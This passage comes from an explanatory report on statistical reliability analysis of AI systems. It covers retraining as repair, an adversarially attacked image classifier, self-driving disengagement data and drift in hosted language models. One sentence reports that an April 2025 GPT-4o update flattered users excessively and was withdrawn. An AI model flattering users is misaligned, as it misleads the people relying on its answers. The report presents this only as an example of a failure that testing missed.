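where λ₀ is the initial rate and θ sets how quickly it falls. Failures never stop completely, but they become steadily rarer.

### Retraining as a repair

Retraining, which Pan and colleagues count as a repair, breaks the assumption that a repair adds no new faults.

Suppose auditors find 10 wrong payments among 100,000 past claims, and the insurer retrains its model. The new version decides 7 of those 10 claims correctly but makes 5 wrong payments on claims that the old version decided correctly, so the total falls only from 10 to 8. If the insurer tested the new version only on the 10 past failures, it would miss the new errors and conclude that retraining had removed 70% of wrong payments. Even the drop from 10 to 8 could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur about 77% of the time. The comparison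 also requires claims that the new version did not see in training.

Retraining also takes time. A model that confuses floods with storms will keep doing so until the insurer installs a new version, so one storm might lead to 12 wrong payments with the same cause. The Goel–Okumoto model counts each fault only once, so it would count these 12 losses as one event. A variant called the delayed S-shaped model allows for slow detection or reporting of faults, but it doesn't count repeated losses either.

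Giving each version of the model its own failure rate is more suitable. Pan and colleagues suggest recording the model version, document collection, tools and memory policy, and including them as explanatory variables in the model of N(t). The estimated effect of a new version can then be positive or negative, whereas a growth model assumes that repairs help.

### A classifier retrained under attack

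Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, applied growth models to an image classifier that they repeatedly attacked and retrained. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network on 50,000 CIFAR10 images until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
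2. Alter images from the remaining 10,000 with two kinds of attack. One changes the pixels in a single step in the direction that increases the network's error, and the other uses several smaller steps.
3. Mix the altered images with clean ones and count the network's mistakes.
4. Retrain the network on the mixture and repeat the process, for example for 30 rounds.

The growth models assume a total of ω failures waiting to be discovered. Let h(s) be the basic chance that a hidden failure comes to light in round s, and let g(s) adjust that chance for conditions such as the strength of the noise and the mix of attacks. The expected number of failures found by round t simplifies to

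m(t) = ω × [1 − Π (1 − h(s))^g(s)], with the product taken over rounds 1 to t.

A round with a g of 2 therefore reveals as many failures as two ordinary rounds. Faddi and colleagues fitted the models to the first 90% of the data and used them to predict the rest. Models that included the conditions described failure discovery more accurately than those that did not.

This is good evidence that analysts should record the conditions of each test, but weaker evidence that growth models suit retraining. The formula assumes a fixed number of failures, ω, while each retraining can remove some failures and create others. A flexible curve can still fit the running total of failures, because that total never falls. The prediction test was also short, covering only three of the 30 rounds. In service, an analyst would not know the strength or mix of future attacks.

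Faddi and colleagues also modelled the classifier's accuracy, which can fall as well as rise. They estimated each round's change in accuracy from the conditions in that round. The attacks reduced accuracy at first, but it recovered and then improved as retraining continued. This model fits retraining more naturally because it does not assume that every repair helps.

### Self-driving cars in California

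The best-known public record of recurrent failures in an AI system comes from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report every disengagement and each car's monthly mileage. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed reports from the four companies that tested extensively between December 2017 and November 2019. A journal published the study in 2022 with Min as first author.

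| Company | Cars | Miles driven | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 |

The study models each car's disengagements as a non-homogeneous Poisson process with the rate

λ₀(t) × x(t),

where x(t) is the car's mileage on day t, in thousands, and λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per 1,000 miles on that day. A car that drives twice as far should therefore have twice as many disengagements. The analysts fitted three standard growth curves to λ₀(t), along with a more flexible curve called a spline.

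According to the best-fitting growth curves, Waymo's rate fell from nearly 0.1 per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. Cruise's fell from 0.2 to about 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to about 0.1. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Hong, Min and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved overall.

Pony AI's extreme starting rate is weak evidence, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day. Waymo's trend is less steady than the summary makes it appear. The curve from the published parameters rises from 0.076 to 0.094 over the first eight months and then falls to 0.056.

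### Why Waymo's improvement disappears

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements using each company's monthly totals. They assumed that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month, and checked whether the monthly counts varied more than expected under a Poisson process. The intervals below follow from their estimates.

| Company | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% interval | Variance compared with Poisson |
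|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% | 2.0 times |
| Cruise | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | 1.1 times |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | −20% to −6% | 3.0 times |
| Zoox | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% | 1.1 times |

Waymo averaged about 9 disengagements a month, but the variance of its monthly counts was twice what the Poisson model assumes, so the model understates the uncertainty in the trend. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the trend's standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. Before the correction, the estimated trend of −0.021 on a logarithmic scale was 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold for significance. Afterward it was only 1.3 below.

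Waymo may still have improved. Over the whole period, the interval for the change in its disengagement rate runs from a 70% fall to a rise of more than 25%. Pan and colleagues recommend that a company with such a result keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same correction.

The earlier study tested for extra variation between cars and found almost none, but a new route or software release that affected the whole fleet for a month would not make one car differ from another. The spline fitted Waymo's record considerably better than any of the growth curves, which also suggests the rate moved up and down during the two years. The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't explain the variation, which could come from changes in routes or in the fleet.

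### What a disengagement leaves out

Hong, Min and colleagues used disengagements partly because it can be hard to determine who was responsible for a collision. But the test driver can decide to take over, so the count of disengagements depends on the driver's caution as well as the car's ability.

Suppose two fleets each meet 10 dangerous situations per 100,000 miles. In the first, drivers take over early, in 8 of the dangerous situations and 20 harmless ones. In the second, they take over in 4 dangerous situations and 2 harmless ones. The first fleet has 28 disengagements and the second has 6, although the cars are equally dangerous. A company could also lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous.

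The California data do not include the car's speed or whether it was on a busy street or a freeway, so an analyst cannot adjust for how difficult the driving was. Collisions are closer to actual harm than disengagements are, but they are rarer. Zheng and colleagues also note that the public collision data do not identify the individual car. Pan and colleagues warn against adding collisions to disengagements without a model of their severity.

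Once a company removes the backup driver, nobody is in the car to take over, so the car could drive into a construction zone without adding to the disengagement count. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

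The ban also changes the operational profile. If Waymo's failure rate per mile fell over the following months, the cause could be the absence of freeway driving rather than a software repair. An analyst would have to compare the failure rate on street miles before and after the ban.

### Deciding whether a repair worked

The insurer faces the same difficulty with smaller numbers. Suppose it finds 12 wrong payments in the 120,000 claims before a repair and 5 in the 120,000 claims after it. The rate has fallen by more than half, but if the repair had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 14% of the time. If the insurer's monthly counts vary as much as Waymo's, the evidence is even weaker.

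The timing of repairs can make them look more effective than they are. The insurer's alarm in the previous section sounds at 8 wrong payments in a month, while a system in its original condition averages 3.6. If the alarm sounds by chance and the insurer makes a useless repair, the expected count for the next month is still 3.6, which would look like a 55% improvement. The insurer should therefore compare the months after a repair with a long earlier period, not only with the bad month that prompted it.

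Any such comparison requires failure reports that give the exposure and the exact configuration.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

A customer who uses a model over the internet may not know when it has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

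Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test measured a change in the usual answer, not a loss of mathematical ability. Many of the programs failed only because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Chen and colleagues later tested a mix of prime and composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%.

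The criticism matters more for judging a model's ability than for judging its reliability in a particular product. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code directly, the new formatting marks would have stopped the code from working, however good it was.

An update can also cause a problem that the supplier's tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days.

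A model's responses can get worse even when nobody has changed its weights. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had degraded Claude's responses in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests had not detected the problems that users were reporting.

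If the insurer's system made wrong payments ten times as often on 16% of its claims, its overall rate would rise from 0.6 to about 1.5 per 10,000, even though the model's name and version stayed the same. The configuration of a hosted model therefore includes servers that the customer cannot inspect.

The insurer can ask its supplier for a version of the model that does not change and run the same set of difficult claims every day. Suppose the model usually gets 100 of 1,000 such claims wrong. A rise of 30, to 130, would be about three times the largest standard deviation expected from chance, so the insurer would notice it quickly. But if the fault affected only 16% of requests, the count would rise by about 5, too few to notice in one day. The daily test detects changes in the model's behaviour but does not estimate the rate of wrong payments on ordinary claims.

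### When old evidence still applies

Suppose the insurer retrains its model and the next 10,000 claims, about five days' worth, produce no wrong payments. The zero-failure bound then shows with 95% confidence only that the new failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, three times the target. A version that failed on 2 claims in 10,000 would have a 14% chance of passing the same test. The old version may have a much longer record, but the insurer cannot simply add the two records together.

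Some evidence remains valid when the model changes. If conventional software limits automatic payments to $5,000 and the insurer has not altered the software, the evidence for that limit still holds. The rule check's record is less reliable, because the check caught 80% of the exclusions that both old models missed in the earlier example, and a new model may miss different ones.

For the model itself, the insurer can measure what has changed. The failure rate of the new version equals

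the old failure rate − failures that the new version avoids + failures that only the new version makes.

The insurer can run the complete old and new systems on 300,000 past claims that it kept out of the new model's training data. Since a failure is a wrong payment, a new failure can occur only where the new system pays a claim that the old one did not. If there are 600 such claims, auditors can check them in 100 hours at 10 minutes each, compared with 50,000 hours for all 300,000.

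If the auditors find 4 wrong payments among the 600, the new version has added about 0.13 failures per 10,000 claims, with an upper 95% limit of 0.31. If the insurer had already established that the old rate was at most 0.6, the new rate should be at most about 0.9, even if retraining removed none of the old failures. An insurer that knew the old rate less precisely would have to use a higher limit. The result applies only to claims like those in the sample.

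This comparison gives the insurer a reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires such a reason before the old version's record can count for much. The comparison works best for small updates. If the insurer switches to an unrelated model, the two models may disagree on so many claims that a fresh audit is simpler.

### Incident databases without exposure

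Public databases collect failures from many companies, but they cannot supply a failure rate. The expected number of reports is

failure rate × amount of use × share of failures that somebody reports.

The number of failures reported depends on how much a system is used and what share of its failures are reported, as well as on its failure rate. Suppose a database receives 100 reports about chatbots one year and 200 the next. If use tripled and the share of failures reported stayed the same, the failure rate fell by a third. If use stayed the same and journalists became twice as likely to cover a failure, the failure rate did not change.

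The AI Incident Database had 126 incidents when the SMART researchers examined it in 2021, and 878 by the time of Zheng and colleagues' review. Zheng and colleagues explain that the database cannot give the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and some incidents go unreported. The sevenfold increase therefore does not show that AI systems became less reliable, and a count of incidents cannot show which of two companies has the more reliable product.

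Such databases are still useful for learning how systems fail. Zheng and colleagues list bias, inaccuracy, prediction errors and adversarial attacks among the main causes in the 2021 cases, and testers can use such cases to design new tests. Pan and colleagues recommend a registry of agent incidents for looking up past cases but not for estimating rates. They say that researchers still lack a public record of agents in service that lists each failure along with the amount of use, the software versions and the tools.

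The insurer knows how many claims it receives, so it is better placed than a public database. But few customers complain about being paid too much, so the insurer still cannot rely on complaints to count its failures and needs to keep auditing claims at random.
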